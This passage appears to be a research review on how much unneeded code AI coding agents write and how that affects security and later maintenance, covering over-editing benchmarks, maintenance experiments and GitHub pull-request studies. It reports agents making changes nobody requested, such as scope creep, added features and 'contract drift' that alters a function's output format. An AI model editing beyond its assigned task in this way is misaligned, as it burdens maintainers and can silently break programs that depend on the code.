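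Function length also mattered. For most kinds of mistake, the researchers divided the number of faults by the number of places where that mistake could have occurred, such as calls to a function that might return nothing. This corrects for long functions having more such places. In version 3.0, the rate still rose with length from the shortest functions (up to 14 lines) to those of around a hundred lines, then dipped slightly for the longest. Programmers were apparently more likely to get any given step wrong inside a long function. How an agent divides its code into functions may therefore matter as much as how much code it writes.

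### New code and old code

The youngest half of the files in Linux 3.0 had about twice the fault rate of the next youngest quarter. Beyond that, age made no consistent difference. In version 2.4.1, by contrast, files under eight months old had the lowest fault rate, and those between eight months and about two years old had the highest.

New code can improve over time. The Btrfs file system had 36 faults when it joined the kernel in version 2.6.29, 38 one version later and 6 by version 3.0. Across the whole kernel, developers fixed half of all faults within just over a year and 80% within about three years.

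Google has reported a similar pattern for Android, where memory-safety vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Code that stays in use tends to get safer as people gradually find and fix its flaws, provided they don't otherwise change it.

If that holds for agents' code, writing code faster is a risk in itself. A project with a million lines that adds 100,000 in a year ends the year with 9% of its code less than a year old. If it adds 800,000, 44% of its code is that new, the age at which the fewest flaws have been found.

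### Unequal searching

Studies based on reported vulnerabilities count only those that somebody found. Suppose two files each contain ten flaws. Security researchers spend a month on the first and find five, while nobody looks at the second. The records will list five vulnerabilities in the first file and none in the second. If researchers prefer to examine long, frequently changed files in important parts of a program, size and churn will predict known vulnerabilities even where they have no effect on the actual number of vulnerabilities.

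Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out undiscovered flaws, but argue that the known ones are a reasonable sample because both programs are so widely used. Wide use means that many people are looking, but not necessarily that they look equally hard at all 13,568 files.

The Linux study avoids this problem because a static analysis tool searches every file in the same way. It found higher rates of most kinds of fault in files that few people compile or run than in files that belong to a standard, broad configuration of the kernel. Yet the little-used files would probably have fewer reported vulnerabilities. This bias could hide a danger of surplus code in particular, since few people are likely to examine code that nobody needs.

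### Removing unused code

A direct way to test whether cutting code makes software safer is to remove what a program's users don't need and see which known vulnerabilities disappear. Observing finished programs can't settle the question. Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019), in *Less Is More*, ran this kind of removal test on popular PHP web applications. They recorded which code ran while the applications performed typical tasks, removed the rest and found that many past vulnerabilities lay in the code they had removed.

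This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two versions of the application differ only in the removed code. But the benefit depends on which tasks are chosen as typical. Code that handles rare errors or blocks unusual attacks may never run during the recording, and removing it could make the application less secure.

An attacker who exploits a memory error often can't insert new instructions, but may be able to chain together short fragments of the program's own machine code, known as gadgets. Developers of code-stripping tools for compiled programs often measured the benefit by counting the gadgets their tools removed. In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) argued that this count is misleading. If an attack needs five particular gadgets, removing 500 of a program's 1,000 gadgets doesn't stop it when those five remain. Recompiling a smaller program also rearranges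 its machine code, which can create new gadgets that are useful to an attacker.

Their argument is about what an attacker can do after finding a way in. Deleting a function still removes any flaw in it, so a smaller program can have fewer vulnerabilities even if each remaining one is as easy to exploit as before.

Stripping code by usage would also remove only some of the surplus code an agent might write. It would remove an unused helper function or an option that nobody selects, but not a permission check an agent had copied into 20 pages, because each copy runs whenever someone opens its page.

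## Controlled tests of how much unneeded code models add to a repair

Measuring how much of a repair is unneeded code requires knowing how small the repair could have been. This is rarely clear for real bugs, because several different changes may fix the same one. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided the problem by deliberately breaking working programs, so they knew exactly what they had changed and that reversing it would be enough.

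### Breaking working functions

Zhu and colleagues started with 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with correct solutions and tests. They put one or two small faults from a fixed list into each. For example, a comparison might change from `<` to `<=`, a loop might run one step too far, or a list might come out in reverse order. They kept a function only if the faults made it fail its tests.

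The functions average ten lines, and undoing the faults never affects more than two lines. In half the tasks, the repair changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark). A model over-edits when it fixes the function but changes more code than the repair requires.

Zhu and colleagues asked 20 models, five times each, to repair a function that needed only a one-line correction. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its repair passed the same five tests as the one-line correction. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require a long answer.

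### Excess edit distance

Excess edit distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues:

1. strip comments and formatting from every version of the function and split the rest into tokens
2. count the fewest tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the broken function into the model's version, and divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two
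3. do the same for the original, correct function
4. subtract the result for the original from the result for the model

If *d* is the distance from the broken function, then:

excess edit distance = *d*(model's version) − *d*(original)

Suppose a shop's function decides whether an order qualifies for free delivery, and its only line is `return (price + tax) * quantity > limit`, which has 10 tokens. The original had `>=` instead of `>`, so the smallest repair replaces one token, and its distance is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1.

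A model makes this correction but also adds another 10 tokens, `if quantity is None: raise ValueError("missing")`. Its version has 20 tokens, 10 of them inserted and one replaced, so its distance is 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. The excess edit distance is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45.

Excess edit distance depends on the length of the function. The same check added to a 200-token function would score only about 0.05, although a reviewer would have just as much new code to read. Replaced and deleted tokens also count, so a model can get a high score without lengthening the program. The score therefore measures how much of a function the model changed, and is only a rough guide to code volume.

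The score matches what programmers notice. Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them preferred one repair, they chose the one with the lower score in 95% of cases for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness to the original.

A high score doesn't always mean that the model made unneeded edits. One annotator audited 100 high-scoring repairs and judged that 79 contained unneeded edits, 17 (17.7% of the clear cases) were valid fixes that differed from the original code, and 4 were unclear.

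### Differences between models

Some of the results for models that reasoned before answering were:

| Model | Repairs that passed the tests | Average excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91% | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 High | 85% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 76% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 |
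| GPT-5 High | 71% | 0.44 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both repaired most of the functions, but GPT-5.5 added four times as much unneeded code on average. Its repairs also added more branches, loops and nesting, which make code harder to follow.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that correctness and restraint are linked, although they treat the two as separate qualities. Of the 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting they tested, the five that passed at least 89% of the tasks all had an average excess below 0.1, while the seven that passed fewer than 75% were all above 0.26. This may be because every unneeded change is another chance to break something. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly raised the pass rate.

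Over-editing didn't fall steadily as models got larger. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, pass rates generally rose with size, but the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared directly, but GPT-5.5 averaged 0.30 with or without it, and GPT-5.4's average rose from 0.33 without it to 0.39 with it.

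The wording of the request may have inflated all these scores because it ended with "Fix and complete my function," and adding missing input checks arguably counts as completing it.

### Kinds of over-editing

GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs, those with an excess of at least 0.5, into five kinds. Five models had written them, and one repair could belong to several kinds:

| Kind | Share of repairs | Example |
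|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Adding text parsing and handling for several input types when one condition was wrong |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Replacing a short calculation with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Saving measurements as one list instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and extra curves to a chart |
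| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

These extreme cases make up about 6% of the 8,195 working repairs that the five models produced. About a third of all working repairs had no excess.

GPT-5.5, which sorted the repairs, had also written 40% of them. Without those repairs, the share with defensive generalisation falls to 53% and the share with data-flow rewrites rises to 70%. When Zhu and colleagues had five models label a sample independently, the models agreed well on most kinds but only moderately on contract drift.

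Contract drift may be the most troublesome of the five for a maintainer. Another program that reads the measurements line by line will fail when it receives them as a single list, even though the repaired function passes its own tests.

### Precision in debugging

Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also put bugs into working programs, but they used AI models to write the bugs and placed up to four in one program. They scored each repair on precision, the share of edited lines that were necessary, and recall, the share of bugs fixed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while editing ten lines, its recall is 100% but its precision is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. The benchmark is slightly more lenient, because it allows a couple of extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

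All the models had instructions to make minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests about 76% of the time, but 72% of Claude's edited lines were necessary, compared with only 40% of GPT's. In a smaller test without the instructions, fewer than 20% of GPT-5.1-Codex's edited lines were necessary. These scores would be higher on a more typical set of bugs, because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 easy examples that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly.

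On a harder set, with bugs of several lines and some files from real repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the tests 76% of the time and had a precision of 78%. GPT-5.5 passed more often, at 84%, but had a precision of only 61%. The model that repairs more bugs therefore doesn't always make smaller edits, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest.

Zhu and colleagues gave each model one chance to answer, whereas a coding agent can run tests and try again. Chai and colleagues tested both approaches on 500 programs. With three attempts and access to the tests and error messages, models fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code did best, at about 50%. The models apparently responded to a failed test by rewriting more code instead of using it to find the faulty line.

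Chai and colleagues inspected working but imprecise repairs by hand and found that 67% modified code that was already correct. Only 10% added redundant checks, which were more common in Zhu and colleagues' extreme cases. The instruction to make minimal edits in Chai and colleagues' test may have discouraged additions more than rewrites.

### Patches for real bug reports

Small functions with artificial faults make measurement easy, but agents mostly work in large repositories. Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with developers' patches for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They counted only patches that passed the tests, and removed new files, changes to test files and anything not written in Python. They then divided the number of characters in the agent's patch by the number in the developer's.

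For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Newer models tended to write longer patches, and a model's success rate was a poor predictor of how long its patches were, on average, relative to the developer's. This average ratio can be misleading. If one patch is twice as long as the developer's and another is half as long, the average is 1.25, even though neither the model nor the developer writes longer patches overall.

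Wang and colleagues also asked two AI models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why the longer patches were longer. A patch could have several causes:

- verbose implementation, such as a loop where a built-in function would do (about 60%)
- scope creep, or changes that nobody had asked for (50–65%)
- overly defensive code (20–30%)
- excessive documentation (20–30%)
- over-engineering, such as unnecessary classes and options (about 10%)

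These shares warrant caution because neither model could answer that the extra code was needed. The instructions required both models to assume that the developer's patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and to name at least one cause.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on the same benchmark. The median system changed 2.2 times as many lines as the developers did, and its patches had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of paths through the code.

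### Taking patches apart

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested whether the extra lines were needed. They used 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are much newer than those in the other studies. All of them ran in the same agent program, GitHub's Copilot CLI.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, close to Luo and colleagues' figure. But 60% of all lines agents changed were in test files, which this comparison excluded from the developers' patches. Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer. Counting only code, not documentation or comments, the ratio was 0.86, so agents changed slightly less code than developers.

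This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who also left out tests. They studied older models with a different agent program and counted characters, including comments in Python files. They also averaged the ratios, which gives a few very long patches a lot of weight. But the upward trend they found may not have continued in the newest models' code.

Goel and colleagues then divided each working patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and ran the tests again. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers. Three models left more, all of them versions of Google's Gemini Flash. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share was 24%.

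Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks as part of the fix itself, and only 154 (4%) while exploring or reproducing the bug.

Longer tasks gave agents more opportunity to add unneeded code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that mostly asks agents to build new features, about 20% of agents' code blocks were unneeded, roughly the same share as for developers. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

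Testing a patch by removing whole blocks misses unneeded code inside them. A ten-line loop that could have been one line still counts as needed, because the fix fails without it. A new file counts as a single block, so a 300-line file with 20 useful lines would count as entirely needed. This method therefore can't detect verbose implementation, which Wang and colleagues' judges named as a leading cause of long patches.

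### The developer's patch as a yardstick

Tests can also pass when needed code is missing. Goel and colleagues found that, across all the developers' patches, the tests passed without a third of the code blocks. Experienced developers are unlikely to have written that much useless code, so some of those blocks probably handled situations that no test covered.

To check this, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that called the changed code with and without each apparently unneeded block. They ran the same scripts on the developer's version. If removing an agent's block changed the program's behaviour, and the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, they reclassified the block as needed. They also tried a looser rule, under which any block that changed behaviour counted as needed. The average share of unneeded code blocks per patch was:

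| Blocks that count as needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Those the tests require | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Those, plus blocks that match the developer's behaviour | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Those, plus any block that changes behaviour | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Agents do better than developers under two of the rules and much worse under the third, which compares behaviour with the developer's patch. That rule favours developers because their own patch is the standard. Any block of theirs that does something passes automatically, while an agent's block passes only if the developer made the same choice.

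The choice of tasks also matters. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote larger patches than the reference on one set of feature requests, FeatBench, and smaller ones on another, FeatureBench. Each FeatureBench task starts from a working program with at least 100 lines deleted, and the reference patch restores them. An agent can easily write a smaller patch if the original code was longer than it needed to be.

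### What the extra lines do

None of these studies counted vulnerabilities, so they can't show whether the extra code makes software less secure, but they do show that much of it affects how the program behaves.

The tests that agents add are often useful. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into repaired programs. The agents' new tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. Counting every added test as unneeded code would therefore penalise agents for some of their more helpful lines.

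Unneeded product code is harder to judge. Of the agents' blocks that the tests didn't require, 89% changed the program's behaviour, such as by raising an error for an unusual input or suppressing one. For 45% of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's code without the block, so the agent had probably changed something that nobody asked for. A block that raises an error could stop an attack, but one that suppresses an error could hide a failed permission check. The tests don't show which blocks are harmful, because they pass with or without them.

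## Experiments in which code is extended or maintained later

A patch can pass every test and still make the next change harder. The repair studies can't detect this because they evaluate each patch once, without building on it. In a real project, an agent adding a feature in June may have to work around code it wrote in May. Several recent experiments have tested what happens when code is extended or maintained later.

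### How SlopCodeBench works

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs from scratch and then extended them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, which add new requirements.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds its first version entirely around Python will later have to rewrite much of it or work around it.

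At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of how it wrote that code. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design. It sees a few examples of correct output but never the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes the new tests and those of all earlier checkpoints.

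### Verbosity and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also scored the code itself at each checkpoint. Verbosity is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a "mass", which depends on its cyclomatic complexity (number of paths) and its length:

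mass = complexity × √lines

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a 150-line program for searching invoices has three functions:

| Function | Lines | Complexity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 | 15 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| Load | 25 | 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Report | 25 | 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only the search function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. If 30 lines match a wasteful pattern, 45 are duplicates and 15 are both, then 60 different lines count as verbose, and verbosity is 60 ÷ 150 = 0.4.

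The cutoff at 10 makes erosion sensitive to how an agent divides its code. If someone split the search function into two 50-line functions with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would fall from 0.75 to zero, although the program would have about the same length and number of branches. Both scores are proportions, so a program can double in length without either one changing, and neither score counts vulnerabilities.

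### Results for agents

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. This figure is low partly because, under the strict scoring, one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints and the tests of the main features at 66.8%.

Some of the results for the 15 models were:

| Model | Strictly solved | Cost per checkpoint | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
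|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | $0.66 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | $0.72 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | $0.74 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | $3.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | $2.17 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | $0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average program went from about 4 highly complex functions to about 24. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first it read the user's options with a standard library call. By the end, it handled seven options by hand, with two nearly identical blocks of code for each, so an auditor would have to check all 14 blocks.

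Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from copying. The share of duplicated lines almost doubled over the average run, while the share that matched a wasteful pattern barely changed. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered both scores at the start but did little to slow their growth.

On SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the least verbose and least eroded code. This is almost the reverse of the ranking in Zhu and colleagues' repair test, where Claude Opus 4.7 made much smaller edits than either GPT model. The tasks and agent programs differ, but a possible reason is that the smallest way to add a feature is often to put another branch in an existing function. Moving shared code into a new function changes more lines at first, but may greatly reduce the number that have to be changed later. Training agents to make the smallest possible edit could therefore make their programs worse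 over time.

The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. Erosion was a poor predictor of the next checkpoint's pass rate (correlation −0.02) and cost (0.17). The number of lines was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Longer programs tended to cost more to extend and were somewhat more likely to fail. Length may not be the cause, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may also have the hardest requirements.

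These results may already be out of date. In October 2026, GPT-5.5 was still first, at 14.3%, on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research. The leaderboard listed no newer models, although GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the company's other leaderboards. It gives GPT-5.5 a verbosity score of 0.27, compared with 0.32 in the paper, and describes 341 wasteful patterns, compared with the paper's 137 rules. Verbosity scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the benchmark.

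### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each to see how the code changed over time:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose | in 75.5% of runs | in 68% of repositories |
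| Erosion rose | in 77% of runs | in 53% of repositories |

Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. But verbosity rose almost as often in human projects, so growing more verbose with age is not unique to agents' code.

The comparison has no control group of human programmers solving the same 36 problems. The agents wrote new command-line tools and web services, while the repositories include scientific libraries with up to two million lines. A small tool that interprets many options may naturally concentrate its complexity in one function. The repositories are also still maintained, so projects that became too messy to continue are probably missing.

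Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, close to the averages of 0.19 and 0.37 for projects with at least 10,000 stars. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

The list of wasteful patterns is a bigger problem because Orlanski and colleagues designed it to catch waste by agents, basing it partly on verbose code they had observed and on complaints from social media. A list of human programmers' bad habits might have produced a smaller gap. The twofold difference in erosion is more convincing because erosion is measured with a standard complexity metric and a cutoff from a popular code analysis tool.

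High verbosity can also result from a reasonable design. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used AI library, scored 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

The comparison of speed is the weakest part. Per step, verbosity grew 6.6 times as fast in agents' programs as in people's, and erosion grew 5.0 times as fast. But a step for agents was a checkpoint with new features, while a step for people was the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain one small fix or years of work.

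### Starting the same task from human and agent code

Other benchmarks give agents long sequences of tasks. In one by Deng and colleagues, which Orlanski and colleagues cite, pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. But a sequence can't show whether agents fail later tasks because of the code they left behind or because those tasks are harder. Two experiments separated these explanations by giving agents the same task twice, once starting from developers' code and once from agents' code.

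In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the contents of the relevant functions. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept only the versions that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task starting from both the original functions and the rewritten ones.

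Agents did worse with the rewritten functions in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average gap was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded. Changes in how the rewritten functions checked input or handled errors predicted which attempt succeeded. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the developer's would have raised an error. When the rewritten code contained such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. However, an AI judge traced the failure directly to the change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined. The length and complexity of the rewritten functions did not predict which attempt succeeded, although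 the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The rewritten functions had passed the existing tests, and the difference appeared only when someone tried to build on them. This is worrying for security and suggests that counting lines would miss much of the problem.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, on 100 sequences of three real tasks from 50 Python projects. Each system ran with two models and attempted the second and third tasks both from the developers' code and from its own earlier code. The share of these tasks solved was on average 5.6 percentage points lower when systems started from their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

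Pan and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which required the program to pass the tests of all earlier tasks as well. They split the results by whether the agent's code was already failing some of those tests when the new task began:

| Agent's code at the start | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
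| Passing earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The whole disadvantage came from code that was already failing. Agents almost never fixed these failures, and sometimes copied the faulty logic into new features. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the agents didn't have access to the earlier tests. In most real projects an agent could run those tests, which would at least reveal that something was broken.

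When the agent's own code passed the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The number of extra lines the agent had written was not clearly related to later success or to how much text the model had to process. This is evidence against the idea that surplus code quickly makes a program harder for agents to change. However, surplus code had little chance to build up over three small tasks. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and the median developer patch changed only 17 lines outside the tests.

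The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. If we count only whether agents solved the new task, Pan and colleagues' results for code that passed its tests don't rule out a disadvantage of up to 4 points, which is about the average Patel and colleagues found for bug fixes. Pan and colleagues also used newer models.

One of their cases shows how a narrow fix can cause trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developer had defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. New code in the project then relied on the developer's replacements, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task.

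### The Echoes of AI trial

In both of those experiments, an agent did the later work. People may struggle more than agents with long or badly organised code, because they read much more slowly. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers find it harder to extend code that someone else wrote with AI help.

The trial had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second, 75 new participants each added another feature to a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without using AI. Forty extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended code written without AI.

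The second group of developers took a median of 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI assistance. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code was about the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale, and tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups.

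These results rule out a very large harm but not a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase, but they had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers had to replace many recorded times with participants' own estimates. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the trial can't show how much harder the code was for those who gave up.

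The experiment also showed one sign of the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues found in agents' programs. Among people who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function more complex, compared with 31% of those who extended other code. However, they also more often simplified complex functions enough to remove the problem, in 20% of cases compared with 9%.

The trial provides little evidence about code volume, because most participants with AI assistants didn't write unusually large amounts of code. The paper's table gives a median of 123 added lines with AI and 166 without, although its text reports a lower median without AI. The average was much higher with AI, 643 lines compared with 216, because of a few extreme cases. One participant added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library.

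Human involvement may explain the difference from SlopCodeBench. Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, mostly with tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who reads each suggestion can reject an unnecessary function or move duplicated code into one place. The code also changed hands only once, while SlopCodeBench's agents extended their programs up to seven times with nobody cleaning up in between. The growing gap in Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that one hand-over may be too few to show the full harm.

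The trial also couldn't measure what happens when programmers no longer understand their own code, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code they received. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. These people lost most of their advantage when they had to do a later extension task without the agent.

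## Repository studies of duplication and upkeep in agent-written code

In the maintenance experiments, researchers chose the tasks and nobody relied on the finished programs. Public repositories show what agents contributed to real projects and how much maintenance that code needed afterwards. But developers don't assign tasks to agents at random, so agents' code may differ from people's only because agents get different tasks.

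### How researchers recognise agents' pull requests

Most of these studies use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories by 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, the dataset also includes the code changes, comments, reviews and history. Codex opened 65% of this smaller set and Claude Code 1.4%.

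Pull requests by Copilot and Devin are easy to recognise because both agents have their own bot accounts. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, so researchers look for other traces. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) searched for branch names beginning with "codex/" or "cursor/" and for descriptions containing "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

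A developer can remove these traces by renaming the branch or deleting the line, and code pasted from a chatbot leaves none. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, also found misclassified and missing pull requests in AIDev. These studies count a pull request as "human" if it shows no sign of an agent. Some of these pull requests contain AI-written code, which probably makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are.

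### Code that repeats existing functions

When programmers duplicate code, they often copy and paste it, and text-matching tools can find the copies. An agent may instead write a new function that does the same job as an existing one using different code. For example, a shop's website may already have a function that adds tax and delivery to an order, and an agent may write another with different variable names and a different kind of loop.

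Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python toolkit for building AI agents. They used a model that turns each function into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for functions that do similar things. They left out functions that the author had only moved or renamed, and compared every new function *f* with every function *g* already in the repository:

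redundancy score = highest cosine similarity between any *f* and any *g*

If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.4 and 0.9, its redundancy score is 0.9.

The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The score measures how similar the closest match is, so this does not mean that agents duplicated 1.87 times as many lines. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances to get a high score. The averages are so low that many pull requests probably scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If so, agents could have a higher average partly because they add functions more often. Huang and colleagues checked only ten results by hand, so the finding justifies looking for reworded duplicates in other projects but does not establish how common they are.

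In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines per file (23.8 and 23.0). People removed more lines than agents (25.5 compared with 16.6), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on the larger set. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers suspect that AI-written code looks plausible enough for reviewers to overlook its redundancy.

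That may be true, but the study doesn't show that reviewers were pleased with the redundant code, because it measured redundancy only in crewAI and their emotions across all the Python projects. Reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a bot. A polite comment can also ask an agent to delete its new function and call the existing one.

### Upkeep after merging

If agents' code is repetitive or badly organised, maintainers should eventually have to do more work on it. Kraishan looked for this extra work in the 90 days after merging. The human comparison group consisted of 4,027 pull requests from 810 repositories in which agents also worked. The clearest differences were in reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change:

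| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |

Codex's rate was about half the human rate, and Devin's was about a quarter higher than the human rate. The other three agents' rates were not statistically distinguishable from the human rate, though Claude Code had only 267 merged pull requests in this comparison, too few for a precise estimate.

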